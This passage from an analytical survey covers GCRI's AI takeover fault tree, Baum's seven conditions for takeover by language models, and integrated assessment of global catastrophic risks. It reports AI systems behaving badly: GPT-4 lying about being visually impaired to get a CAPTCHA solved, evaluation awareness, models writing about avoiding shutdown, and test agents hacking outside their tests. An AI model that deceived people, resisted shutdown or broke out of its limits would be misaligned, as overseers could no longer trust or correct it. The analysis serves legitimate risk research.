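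The analysis is more useful for decisions about confinement. Cutting an AI off from the outside world makes containment failure less likely, but it may also prevent the AI from learning human values through contact with people. Bostrom has proposed physically isolating the scientists on a single international project, while Goertzel prefers an open project in which the AI engages with many minds. In the model, confinement lowers the total risk only if it reduces the probability of containment failure by a larger factor than it raises the probability of unsafe goals. This rule holds for any probabilities of the other conditions, as long as confinement does not affect them. Baum and colleagues suggested that giving the confined AI a large set of human decisions and ethical reflections might reduce the conflict.

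### What AGI specialists expected

Baum and colleagues recommended formal expert surveys to improve such estimates. In 2009, before GCRI existed, Baum had helped run a survey that asked 21 people mostly about timing (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011, *How long until human-level AI?*). The magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), describes 11 of them as academics, including six doctoral students. All but four were doing AI research.

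Participants gave dates, with ranges of confidence, for four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solving problems like a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a review by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 (10% chance), 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%). Participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed about the order of those three. One thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, since passing the test requires imitating human weaknesses.

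The survey also asked how $100 billion a year in funding would change the dates. Most participants expected little effect, and several thought it would slow progress by drawing researchers into administration and money-making. Some questions mistakenly gave the amount as $1 billion because of a typing error, which complicates this result.

The survey question closest to ASI-PATH was how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI to pass the Turing test. Four participants put the chance above 60% whoever built it, but answers varied enormously. Some participants feared the AI itself, and others the people who would control it. ASI-PATH models only the danger from the AI itself, so even a much larger survey with this wording could not provide a probability for its tree.

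People who attend a conference on building AGI are likely to believe it is achievable, and AI Impacts warns that the sample probably leaned towards early dates. In a 2006 poll of AI researchers, most of whom did not specialize in AGI, 41% said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. That question set a higher bar, so the sample explains only part of the difference. Expertise may not help much with such predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not distinguish those of experts from those of non-experts. In a 2023 survey listed by AI Impacts, 1,714 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

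### Conditions that fail together

As in the nuclear model, each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, which people find hard to judge. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which also estimates AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of its premises, notes that readers may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Critics call a related error the "multiple stage fallacy", in which an analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. For example, six conditions at 50% each multiply to less than 2%.

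The risk also depends on whether safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. In ASI-PATH, an AI skilled at deception might defeat both containment and training. If the two sets of goal measures in the invented example always failed together, the probability of catastrophe would be 7.2% whichever gate was correct.

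The comparison of Bostrom and Goertzel also implicitly assumes independence. The formula applies each weight separately, as if learning that Bostrom was right about one condition gave no information about the others. If one of the two men were right about everything, and each was equally likely to be that one, the probability would be the average of 0.51 and 0.10, or about 0.31 instead of 0.26. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Correlation among safeguards is a more serious problem because it can change a result by orders of magnitude.

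### Routes outside the tree

Barrett and Baum acknowledged that other AI scenarios could cause great harm, and Sotala has described many of them. Sotala (2018) argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI need not be superintelligent to be catastrophic if it is good enough at one dangerous thing, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. It also doesn't need a decisive strategic advantage, since an AI that attacked too early and lost might still kill hundreds of millions of people. Companies and governments might also hand over decisions to AI one at a time because it was profitable, until they could no longer take them back.

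ASI-PATH has "other" branches for unknown kinds of seed AI and unknown safety methods, but none of them lets a catastrophe happen without a superintelligence in control. Its result is therefore at most the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the general point in a formula, where E is an existential outcome and C is the catastrophe that an analyst has modelled:

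P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Dropping the second term means assuming that it is zero. Baum and colleagues called 0.25 a likely overestimate, and they were right about the modelled path, given what they had left out of it. But the total risk from AI also includes the omitted routes, and nobody knows whether adding them would raise the estimate by more than the correction lowers it.

### Precision and structure

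The 2017 calculation uses single values rather than ranges like those in the 2013 nuclear model. Baum and colleagues attached enough caveats that no one should take 0.25 literally, but a range would have shown how little the inputs constrain the result.

Ranges would not have addressed doubt about the fault tree itself. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk estimate gives the probability of a disaster assuming the estimate's main argument is correct. For a nuclear false alarm, researchers can at least check the steps against a real military procedure. For ASI-PATH, they would have to check the theory of recursive self-improvement, and much of the disagreement among experts is about whether that theory is true.

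*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical methods work where engineers can specify in advance how a system may fail, as in a nuclear plant, and that this condition does not hold for frontier AI. This makes Barrett and Baum's claim about established methods look too confident. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and finds no consensus on whether fault trees or some other structure suit a given AI risk. It does support Barrett and Baum's more modest claim, concluding that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because doing so exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks on the path to harm.

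### One system or many

The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the idea of a single machine that suddenly takes over. *Why They Disagree* (2025) summarizes his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually, developers will add guardrails as systems improve, and good AIs can counter rogue ones. ASI-PATH can accommodate much of this, since it includes soft takeoffs, allows for more than one superintelligence and lists AI enforcement among the interventions. Adopting LeCun's view would lower the probability of containment failure without changing the structure of the tree.

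The fault tree is less suited to modelling how several AIs would affect one another. Sotala points out that if two AIs could each take over given enough time, each has a reason to strike first, even with poor odds. More AIs would then mean more takeover attempts as well as more potential defenders. A fault tree cannot easily show one AI's behaviour changing another's, because its branches lead upward to the top event and never loop back. Jackson and colleagues describe the same limitation in standard Bayesian networks, which are a more flexible kind of model.

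### The model and AI development to 2026

The self-improvement specialist is the route to a seed AI that best fits how AI has since developed. AI has advanced mainly through the scaling of large language models, and Jackson and colleagues list sophisticated code generation and the autonomous execution of complex plans among the results. Recursive self-improvement depends not only on coding ability but also on how far AI systems can improve their successors without human direction. Whole brain emulation, one of the tree's two main branches, has played no part in this progress.

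Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, which favours Goertzel's view that an AI can learn what people value. It also suggests that developers could confine a model after training without depriving it of evidence about human values. But Bostrom worries about what an AI wants, and an AI can know what people value without caring about it.

The case for the sordid stumble has weakened. Baum and colleagues gave that view a weight of 0.9 partly because the AIs of 2017 were far from able to deceive people. By 2026, the experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were worried about "evaluation awareness", in which a system recognizes that it is being tested and so could behave well only during tests. This removes part of the reason for the 0.9 weight, though it does not prove that a treacherous turn would occur.

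The forecasts from 2009 are harder to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. The 2009 surveyors had told forecasters who asked about the Turing test to imagine an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. One forecaster also foresaw that better language processing might let an AI pass a third-grade exam without having a child's intelligence.

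Institutions have taken up some of the proposed interventions. The closest equivalent to review boards is the safety frameworks that AI companies now publish, which set capability thresholds meant to trigger measures such as a pause in deployment. But companies write these rules for themselves, whereas Barrett and Baum wanted boards that could disallow a project. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, so a review board would have many projects to watch. Directly examining what these developers' systems can do is more informative than applying the tree's six conditions, and Baum later attempted this for language models.

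## Checking language models against the conditions for takeover

ASI-PATH described a kind of AI that nobody had built. Once ChatGPT and GPT-4 were in wide use, people began to worry about takeover by existing systems, which could be examined directly. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) listed the characteristics an AI might need to take over the world and compared them with what language models could do. The paper went online in July 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the final version in April 2025.

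Baum concluded that the language models of the time fell well short of the conditions for takeover. Most of his evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, so his conclusion is about early models. Some of the gaps he found have since narrowed, and the comparison can be repeated for later models.

### The seven conditions

The first six conditions are abilities that might let an AI take over. The seventh concerns what it would do with them.

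1. **Intelligence amplification:** the AI can increase its own cognitive abilities, for example by obtaining computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code.
2. **Strategizing:** it can plan towards distant goals in a complex environment, against intelligent opponents.
3. **Social manipulation:** it can get people and institutions to help it, whether or not they realize they are doing so.
4. **Hacking:** it can exploit security flaws in computer systems despite human opposition.
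5. **Technology research:** it can lead the development of technologies, such as weapons, that give it power over people.
6. **Economic productivity:** it can earn money to buy what it needs, or run so much of the economy that people are no longer necessary.
7. **Dangerous goals:** it pursues goals that lead it to take over and then cause a catastrophe, whether as an aim or as a side effect.

Baum connects them in a simple formula:

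risk of takeover catastrophe = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophe, if able)

The first probability depends on conditions 1 to 6, and the second on condition 7. Baum put no numbers into the formula and did not specify how the six abilities combine. These abilities can partly replace one another, unlike the conditions in ASI-PATH. An AI that cannot break into a computer might trick an employee into revealing the password, or earn money to pay for help. Baum warned that the seven conditions "may be neither necessary nor sufficient" for takeover.

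Baum took the six abilities from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where they describe a single AI that rapidly becomes powerful enough to take over alone. Language models work by predicting the next token (a short piece of text), so to illustrate such a takeover, he imagined one that turned all the world's resources into a factory for predicting tokens. His second scenario was a gradual handover of the economy to AI, much like the one Sotala described. As the researcher Andrew Critch describes it, this gradual route corresponds to only three of the six abilities: strategizing, social manipulation and economic productivity.

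Baum avoided the terms AGI and superintelligence in this analysis because he was interested in takeover, which might not coincide with either milestone. Experts at a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly thought definitions of AI based on benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work autonomously for long periods or affect military outcomes.

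### Planning and self-improvement

Baum called strategizing arguably the most important ability for takeover, and early models were bad at it. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense when their word order is reversed, such as "Alice likes Bob". Even after a hint about the format, it produced "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". The researchers attributed the failure to GPT-4's limited ability to plan.

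Some models had also produced text about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, both of which theorists expect from an AI that seeks power. Baum treated this as weak evidence, because a model might only be imitating similar text in its training data.

The evidence on planning has changed, since frontier AI can now carry out complex plans on its own, as Jackson and colleagues noted. Reversing sentences was never a close test of planning against human opponents, so the early failures were weaker evidence about takeover than they seemed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts, considers abilities closer to those in Baum's list. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report says humans could lose control if AI systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term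 plans and resist shutdown. It describes possible early signs of these abilities in current systems, but finds that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is.

For evidence on self-improvement, Baum relied mainly on two studies from 2022. In one, a language model wrote answers to existing maths and science questions, and researchers used the answers to improve its performance on similar questions. In the other, models produced a million new programming problems with solutions, which researchers used to improve the models' coding. Both methods worked, but only within a narrow field. Progress at the frontier still came from companies' spending on computing power and from better hardware and software.

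Baum said he would be much more concerned if existing models were doing most of the leading research on new ones. This is a demanding standard, because even if AI writes most of the code, people may still choose which ideas to test and judge the results. The share of research decisions made without people would therefore be a better measure of whether the standard has been met than the share of code written by AI.

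### Hacking and research

By 2024, people were using language models to find weaknesses in computer systems, collect stolen passwords and extract secrets from tiny changes in a chip's power consumption. Baum did not think this posed a significant takeover risk, because a person directed the work in every case. An AI attempting a takeover would have to hack on its own initiative, for instance to escape restrictions or seize computing power.

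BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British research institute, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, up from 10% in early 2024. These tasks are far easier than the hacking a takeover would require, so the figure is better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how close they are to meeting the condition.

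In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, the computer scientist who chaired the international report cited attacks in late 2025 that used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. A Chinese state-sponsored group was allegedly responsible, so these attacks still fit Baum's description of AI as a tool. Incidents in 2026, in which AI agents under test broke into computer systems outside the test, fit it less well and weaken the distinction on which Baum's assessment of hacking depended. Even so, breaking into one organization is much less than seizing computers around the world and keeping them while their owners fight back.

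The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, but that investment and collaboration could shift the advantage to defenders. The hacking ability an AI would need for takeover therefore depends on how secure its targets are. If their security improved as fast as a model's hacking ability, the model would be no closer to meeting the condition.

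The evidence on technology research has moved in a similar direction. Baum's examples included Galactica, a scientific model that Meta withdrew after three days because it made up science. He noted that the best research models were specialized models trained on scientific data, which made them worse at the other things a takeover would require. By 2026, according to Transformer, the international report was warning that advances in AI's scientific abilities had increased the threat of new biological weapons.

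That warning is mainly about people who might use AI to make a weapon. Baum's fifth condition requires the AI to lead the research for its own purposes, which is harder. But a person with an AI-designed pathogen could cause a global catastrophe without any AI taking over, so a model with a low takeover risk could still be unsafe.

### Persuasion and economic power

Baum thought language models showed the most promise in social manipulation and economic productivity. In a widely reported case, GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep out bots, by claiming to be a person with impaired vision. Another researcher had models play a game in which one player secretly kills the others while they try to identify the killer. The more advanced models did better, though a game with fixed rules is much simpler than real social life.

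Early models also produced fluent text that missed the point. When Goertzel asked ChatGPT for management advice on creating a new universe, it gave advice suited to a small business. Errors like this could spoil an attempt to manipulate people, at least a long one.

Deception also makes the other abilities harder to measure. The 2026 international report raised the same concern about evaluation awareness as Jackson and colleagues' experts, and warned that it makes testing before release less reliable. A poor test result is then weaker evidence of poor ability. Baum had already given three reasons for not setting the probability of takeover to zero: possible hidden abilities, gaps in the evidence, and uncertainty about which abilities an AI would need.

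On economic productivity, Baum doubted that models which invented facts and planned badly could run an entire economy, and he pointed out that AI companies were losing money. Investors have since invested heavily in them. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, put annual investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a share sale could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. These figures partly address Baum's doubt about funding, but they do not show that an AI could use the money for its own ends, since the income belongs to the company.

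For the gradual route to takeover, the amount of work that people hand over to AI matters more than how much AI companies are worth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives an example of why this handover may be slow. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool could therefore do well in testing and still be of little use to a doctor who had not yet recognized the illness. Such hidden errors give hospitals, power companies and armies a reason to keep people in charge, although competition may push them to hand over control anyway.

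### The unresolved question of goals

Baum's 2024 paper found that language models fell far short on six of the seven conditions for takeover, all of them abilities, but left open whether the models meet the seventh, having dangerous goals. His website now describes the result more broadly, saying that models fell short on all seven.

Baum wrote that language models might, at first sight, have dangerous goals. A model designed to predict tokens could predict them better with more computing power, and the task doesn't require humans to exist. But a model that only recognizes patterns in text might not represent a world outside the text at all, and so might have no goal of taking it over. Baum found little reassurance in this second possibility, because such a model would probably be incapable of takeover anyway, and a model that represented the world well enough to take it over might also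 have dangerous goals.

This means the two probabilities in the formula may rise together, so an estimate of the chance of harmful goals based on today's weaker models may not hold for a model capable of takeover.

The argument about tokens also has a weakness, because it assumes that a model wants to do the task it was trained on. Baum acknowledged that some researchers prefer to say that language models have "objectives" rather than goals. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet many choose not to have children, and a model trained to predict text may likewise have no desire to predict it better. This is a good reason to doubt the token factory in particular, but it doesn't show what goals a more capable model would have, or that they would be safe.

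### Baum's assessments in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Baum personally thought that language models probably posed a low continuing risk of takeover. His reasons were that the models had limited abilities and that deep learning, the technique they use to find patterns in large amounts of data, seemed to have fundamental limits. He was somewhat uncertain, because models had already surprised researchers and nobody fully understood how they worked.

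He drew a rough curve in which risk rises as models grow and then levels off. If it levels off before models can take over, making them larger will never be enough for takeover. Developers might run short of data, computing power or money, and he cited a forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. He also mentioned ways around these limits, such as training models on text written by other models. So far the limits have not stopped progress. Bengio told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

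In his April 2025 commentary *Parsing AI risk in early 2025*, Baum observed that expert opinion was sharply divided and explained his own scepticism with the "bags of heuristics" theory of language models. On this theory, a model has a large collection of separate rules of thumb and no unified understanding of the world. It might do well on problems like those in its training data but fail in unfamiliar situations. An AI trying to take over the world would face many such situations, because its human opponents would keep changing their tactics.

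The theory makes Baum's 2024 doubts about deep learning more specific, but it is less reassuring about particular dangers. An agent that breaks into a computer network is dangerous even if it does so using thousands of rules of thumb. A large enough collection of such rules might also cover most of the situations that matter, and nobody knows how large it would have to be.

Baum's April 2026 commentary described the previous year's progress as mixed and proposed a strategy that took account of political difficulties in the United States. In July 2026 he wrote about recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response. Although his attention had moved towards present incidents and what governments could realistically do about them, his main conclusion had not changed. That month his website still called imminent takeover "unlikely", while acknowledging "some worrying uncertainty".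 The only full risk analysis of language models listed there is the 2024 paper, and too much of its evidence is out of date for it to support the same conclusion about the models of 2026 by itself.

### How much protection a missing ability gives

If takeover requires all six abilities, an AI that lacks any one of them cannot take over. This argument is most convincing for strategizing. Baum found it hard to imagine a takeover by an AI that could not plan, and neither hacking skill nor money would obviously make up for that.

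Other gaps in language models' abilities are easier to fill because developers already connect the models to other software. Baum described a system that combined a language model with planning algorithms to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The algorithms made up for the model's weakness in planning, so a language model tested alone can look safer than the system it is part of. Baum thought such combined systems might be the most viable route to takeover involving language models.

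The gradual route also weakens the argument. It depends on three of the abilities, and early models already showed the most promise in two of them, manipulation and economic productivity. In 2024, the main reason to think AI could not take over this way was that models planned poorly, so progress in planning matters more here than progress in hacking or weapons research. People would still have to give AI control of essential systems, and they would have many opportunities to stop.

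Even if every ability is necessary, AI might acquire the missing ones quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that in many fields AI went from below a child's level to expert level within a few years, and that the remaining gap to the best humans is smaller. In chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. The post allows that shortages of computing power or limits of the current approach could slow progress.

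Chess and Go may be misleading examples, since a program can play millions of games against itself and always learn who won. Programming is somewhat similar, because a computer can run code and check the result. An AI cannot practise overthrowing governments in this way. This gives more reason to expect rapid progress in coding, and perhaps in hacking and self-improvement, than in strategy against people.

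Prominent estimates measure different things, which is partly why they do not settle the matter. Axios reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include much besides extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, though he could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months. Ord's date concerns only the first probability in Baum's formula. Baum also doubted that anyone had real expertise on when models would gain particular abilities or how likely they were to cause a catastrophe, and he advised against relying heavily on any one person's view.

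### What should count as a warning

Baum thought the models of 2024 did not justify extreme measures. He recommended monitoring the same characteristics for signs that AI was getting closer to takeover, and suggested that a warning could prompt steps such as halting development until the danger was resolved. Governments would have to act early, since they might be powerless after a takeover.

By this standard, the improvement in hacking since 2024 is a warning sign. But Baum did not specify how large a change should trigger a halt, so two people could accept his framework and the same test results and still disagree about what to do. He deliberately limited how much he published because a detailed account of what an AI needs to take over might help someone build such an AI.

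Evaluators may also detect a change too late. The National Academies warns that cyber abilities are developing faster than people's ability to measure them. Test results also don't directly give the probability of takeover. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research topic from evaluating AI systems. Baum's framework connects the two, but someone still has to decide how much of each ability would be enough for takeover.

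## Integrated assessment of catastrophic risks

To decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on AI safety, arms control or food reserves, a government would have to compare the dangers with one another, along with the measures against them. Even a reliable estimate of a single risk, such as that from language models, would not be enough. GCRI took on this comparison in February 2015, when Baum (2015) introduced integrated assessment as its "new flagship" project in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an American think tank.

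According to *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, a talk notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the project aimed to assess the total risk, identify the most worrying parts of it and find the best ways to reduce it.

There was little earlier work to build on. In 2013, Baum told the charity evaluator GiveWell that he knew of no credible estimate of the total probability of a global catastrophe over the next decade or two (*A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013*). He was unsure whether research across the risks would prove worthwhile, but he thought it was worth trying. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) knew of only one study that had tried to compare measures numerically across a wide range of catastrophes, and that study omitted some of the risks and some promising measures.

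### Why study the risks together

Suppose a food reserve would remove one unit of risk from each of three dangers: nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. For the same price, a specialized measure against any one of them would remove two units. An analyst who studies only one of these dangers will prefer the specialized measure, but the reserve removes more risk in total, three units instead of two.

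Researchers who study each risk separately can also overrate a measure that lowers one risk but raises another, and they can miss links between risks. For example, a country could mistake an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere for a nuclear attack and retaliate, a risk that an astronomer who counts only the blast damage would leave out.

Climate economists used the term "integrated assessment" before GCRI did. They link a model of the economy to a model of the climate to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. One common result is the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. GCRI's version also combines research from several fields to inform a practical decision, but it covers many dangers instead of one. It compares measures by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe, without putting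 a price on the damage.

Baum (2024) objects in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* that climate economists often emphasize catastrophe but say little about how warming would cause one. A government cannot easily choose measures to prepare for a catastrophe if it does not know whether the main danger is famine, war or heat.

### From a list of dangers to a choice of measures

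Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, begin with the size of each risk. They weigh every outcome by its probability. Because they give the distant future full weight, severity depends mostly on whether, after the disaster, humanity dies out, survives without ever rebuilding, or recovers.

Baum and Barrett disagree with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and killing 99%. They reply that Parfit assumed the remaining 1% would soon recover. If the survivors never recovered, the loss could be comparable to extinction. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of catastrophes the largest uncertainty in the field, and a poorly studied one.

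The next step is to find out how the risks affect one another. If they are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where each *p* is the probability of one type. The formula fails if one disaster can cause another, so Baum and Barrett recommend assessing "systems of risk" instead of separate items. Barrett concedes that analysts could model only some of the interactions.

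Analysts then list measures, many of which work against several dangers at once. Cleaner energy and farming reduce several environmental risks, and better relations between states make every kind of large war less likely. Spare capacity in supply chains and local food production would help in almost any disaster that left survivors. Such measures also make it less important to know exactly how large each risk is. If a reserve helps equally against nuclear war and volcanoes, its value depends only on the two risks combined.

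To compare the measures, Baum and Barrett divide the benefit by the cost:

cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − P₁) × X / C

Here P₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the measure, P₁ the probability with it, X the severity of a catastrophe and C the cost of the measure. Because X is the same for every measure, it drops out of the comparison. This avoids having to choose a value for X, which would be difficult because Barrett found published values for preventing a global catastrophe that ranged from $10 billion to infinity. But it also treats all global catastrophes as equally bad, even though Baum and Barrett have just explained why extinction is much worse than a disaster followed by recovery. They acknowledge the problem and leave it for a fuller analysis.

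With a fixed budget, buying the most cost-effective measure first does not always remove the most risk. Suppose the budget is $10 million. One measure costs $6 million and removes 7 units of risk, while two others cost $5 million each and remove 5 units each. The first removes the most risk per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for either of the others, which together would remove 10 units. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem. Barrett still recommends starting with the most cost-effective measure and working down the list, because searching for the best combination could become unmanageable.

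Finally, analysts have to consider what decision-makers will do, since a measure that nobody adopts reduces no risk. Baum and Barrett suggest talking to officials, companies and citizens, dropping measures these groups cannot take, and including the cost of persuasion for measures they are reluctant to take. In line with Baum's earlier advice to start from decision-makers' concerns, they also suggest that someone worried about superintelligence could raise it in a debate about automation and jobs, and someone worried about the climate could promote cycling for its health benefits. Predicting decision-makers' behavior makes the assessment more realistic but also makes it depend on political forecasts, which may be as uncertain as the risks.

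*Democratising Risk* criticizes an influential approach to existential risk for using simple models that treat each threat separately and for relying on expected value under deep uncertainty. GCRI's emphasis on systems partly addresses the criticism of the models, but the criticism of expected value applies fully, because GCRI's framework starts from it.

### What information is worth

A funder who is unsure which measure works best can choose now or pay for research first. The value of information is how much that research is expected to improve the outcome of the decision.

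Suppose option A removes 2 units of risk for certain. Option B costs the same and removes 5 units with probability 0.3, but otherwise does nothing. B's expected reduction is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, so without further information the funder should choose A. If research could reveal beforehand whether B works, the funder would choose B 30% of the time and A the rest of the time:

0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9

Perfect information is therefore worth 2.9 − 2, or 0.9 units of risk.

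Real research is less reliable. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B works, would raise the expected reduction to 2.44 units. It would be worth 0.44 units, about half the value of perfect information, which is the upper limit for any study. If B could remove at most 1.5 units, research on it would have no value for this decision, because the funder would choose A whatever the result.

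Barrett wanted the answer in dollars, so that a funder could compare research with direct action, but without setting a price on human lives. His method finds the research cost at which acting after research is as cost-effective as acting without it. If A and B each cost $1 billion, the funder gets 2 units per billion without research. With perfect information the expected reduction is 2.9 units, which is also 2 units per billion if the total cost is $1.45 billion. The funder should therefore pay up to $450 million for the research.

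Barrett writes that his formula can give research a positive value even when the best measure is expected to be the same before and after the research. This is hard to justify, because in ordinary decision analysis information that could not change the choice has no value.

### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett illustrated the method with two measures against three dangers: visible asteroids, dark comets that telescopes can easily miss, and nuclear war. One measure, tracking asteroids and redirecting any on a collision course, would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years and help only against visible asteroids. The other, a year's food for all seven billion people then alive, would cost $1.8 trillion and help against all three dangers. Barrett assumed that each measure would cut the risks it addressed by somewhere between 10% and 90%.

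If the analysis leaves out nuclear war, a dollar spent on redirection reduces the probability of catastrophe about 20 times as much as a dollar spent on food. If it includes nuclear war, food is about two and a half times as cost-effective. The best choice therefore depends on whether the analysis covers risks other than objects from space, which is the main argument for integrated assessment.

The value of perfect information also rises, from $400 million to $2 billion, because the better choice is less certain and research is more likely to change the decision. Redirection has a 99.9% chance of being the better choice if nuclear war is left out of the analysis, and a 20% chance if it is included.

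Barrett offered these figures only as an illustration, and they depend heavily on his probability of nuclear war, which he called "extremely simple" and which averages a little under 0.04% a year. The 2013 model he built with Baum and Hostetler had given means of 1% to 2% a year for inadvertent war alone. At 1% a year, with everything else unchanged, food would be about 70 times as cost-effective as redirection, and research would be much less likely to change the choice. Not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, which could justify a lower figure, but the gap shows how difficult it is to use one study's numbers in another.

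Barrett noted that no single, well-funded body is responsible for reducing all catastrophic risk at the lowest cost. NASA, for example, has asteroid programmes, but other organizations would have to build up the food reserves. An agency may therefore be unable to act on a finding that food reserves are more cost-effective.

### The global catastrophe threshold

Barrett's calculation counts an event as a global catastrophe only if its harm exceeds a set level, the global catastrophe threshold. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2019) usually defines this threshold as the collapse of modern global civilization. Civilizational collapse is closer to what matters than a number of deaths, but it is harder to connect to anything scientists can measure.

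The risk from asteroids, for example, is hard to assess. One study that Baum and Barrett discuss defined a "cataclysmic" impact as one releasing at least 200 megatons of energy. It found that asteroids only 300 metres across could release that much, and that most of the risk came from those between 300 metres and one kilometre. But no one knows what a 200-megaton impact would do to civilization.

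The choice of threshold can change an estimate considerably. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) discusses an estimated average of 91 deaths a year from asteroids, about half of them from impacts above the threshold for global catastrophe. That figure assumed a threshold well below an asteroid diameter of three kilometres, the best estimate at the time. Larger asteroids are rarer, so the higher threshold would have lowered the estimated death rate.

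In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) argues that because the data are so poor, analysts should consider a wide range of possible human consequences and governments should err on the side of caution. He proposes two policy boundaries for asteroid diameter, 100 metres for global environmental effects and one metre for inadvertent nuclear war. The second is so low because a small explosion in the wrong place might be mistaken for an attack. GCRI's page on the paper mentions an asteroid that exploded near an American air base in Greenland. Objects about a metre across enter the atmosphere many times a year without starting a war, so the lower boundary marks the size at which the danger becomes possible rather than likely.

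Baum's 2024 paper uses the threshold to argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for treating climate change as a global catastrophic risk. In his definition, an event qualifies if there is some chance that its severity S exceeds the threshold S_T:

P(S > S_T) > 0

For many common probability curves this is always true, so he adds a minimum probability below which the risk is trivial.

When two dangers have the same expected death toll, the more uncertain one may be the only one that could become a global catastrophe. Suppose the threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of 10% of humanity, and each danger has an expected death toll of 6%. If the first would kill between 4% and 8%, it cannot reach the threshold. If the second could kill anywhere from 0% to 12%, with every value equally likely, it has a one-in-six chance of reaching it.

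Baum uses this to criticize definitions that count uncertainty against a danger. Ord, for example, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he equates with all the futures still open to it. On Baum's reading, warming of 20°C would not qualify if heat stress were its only effect considered, because people might survive on some coasts and at high altitudes. Such warming could still plausibly cause civilization to collapse.

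The argument works best when the expected harm is below the threshold. If a danger were expected to kill 12% of humanity, widening the range from 11–13% to 6–18% would reduce the chance of crossing the 10% threshold from certainty to two in three, though the danger would still count as a global catastrophic risk. Baum's conclusion that climate change belongs in the category is reasonable, but the category includes both remote and likely catastrophes, so choosing between climate policy and other measures still requires probabilities and costs.

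### Ten ways to estimate a probability

Integrated assessment needs probabilities for very different dangers, and researchers disagree about how to obtain them. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods on their rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness for policy and communication, and ease of use for a small research group.

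| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Accessibility |
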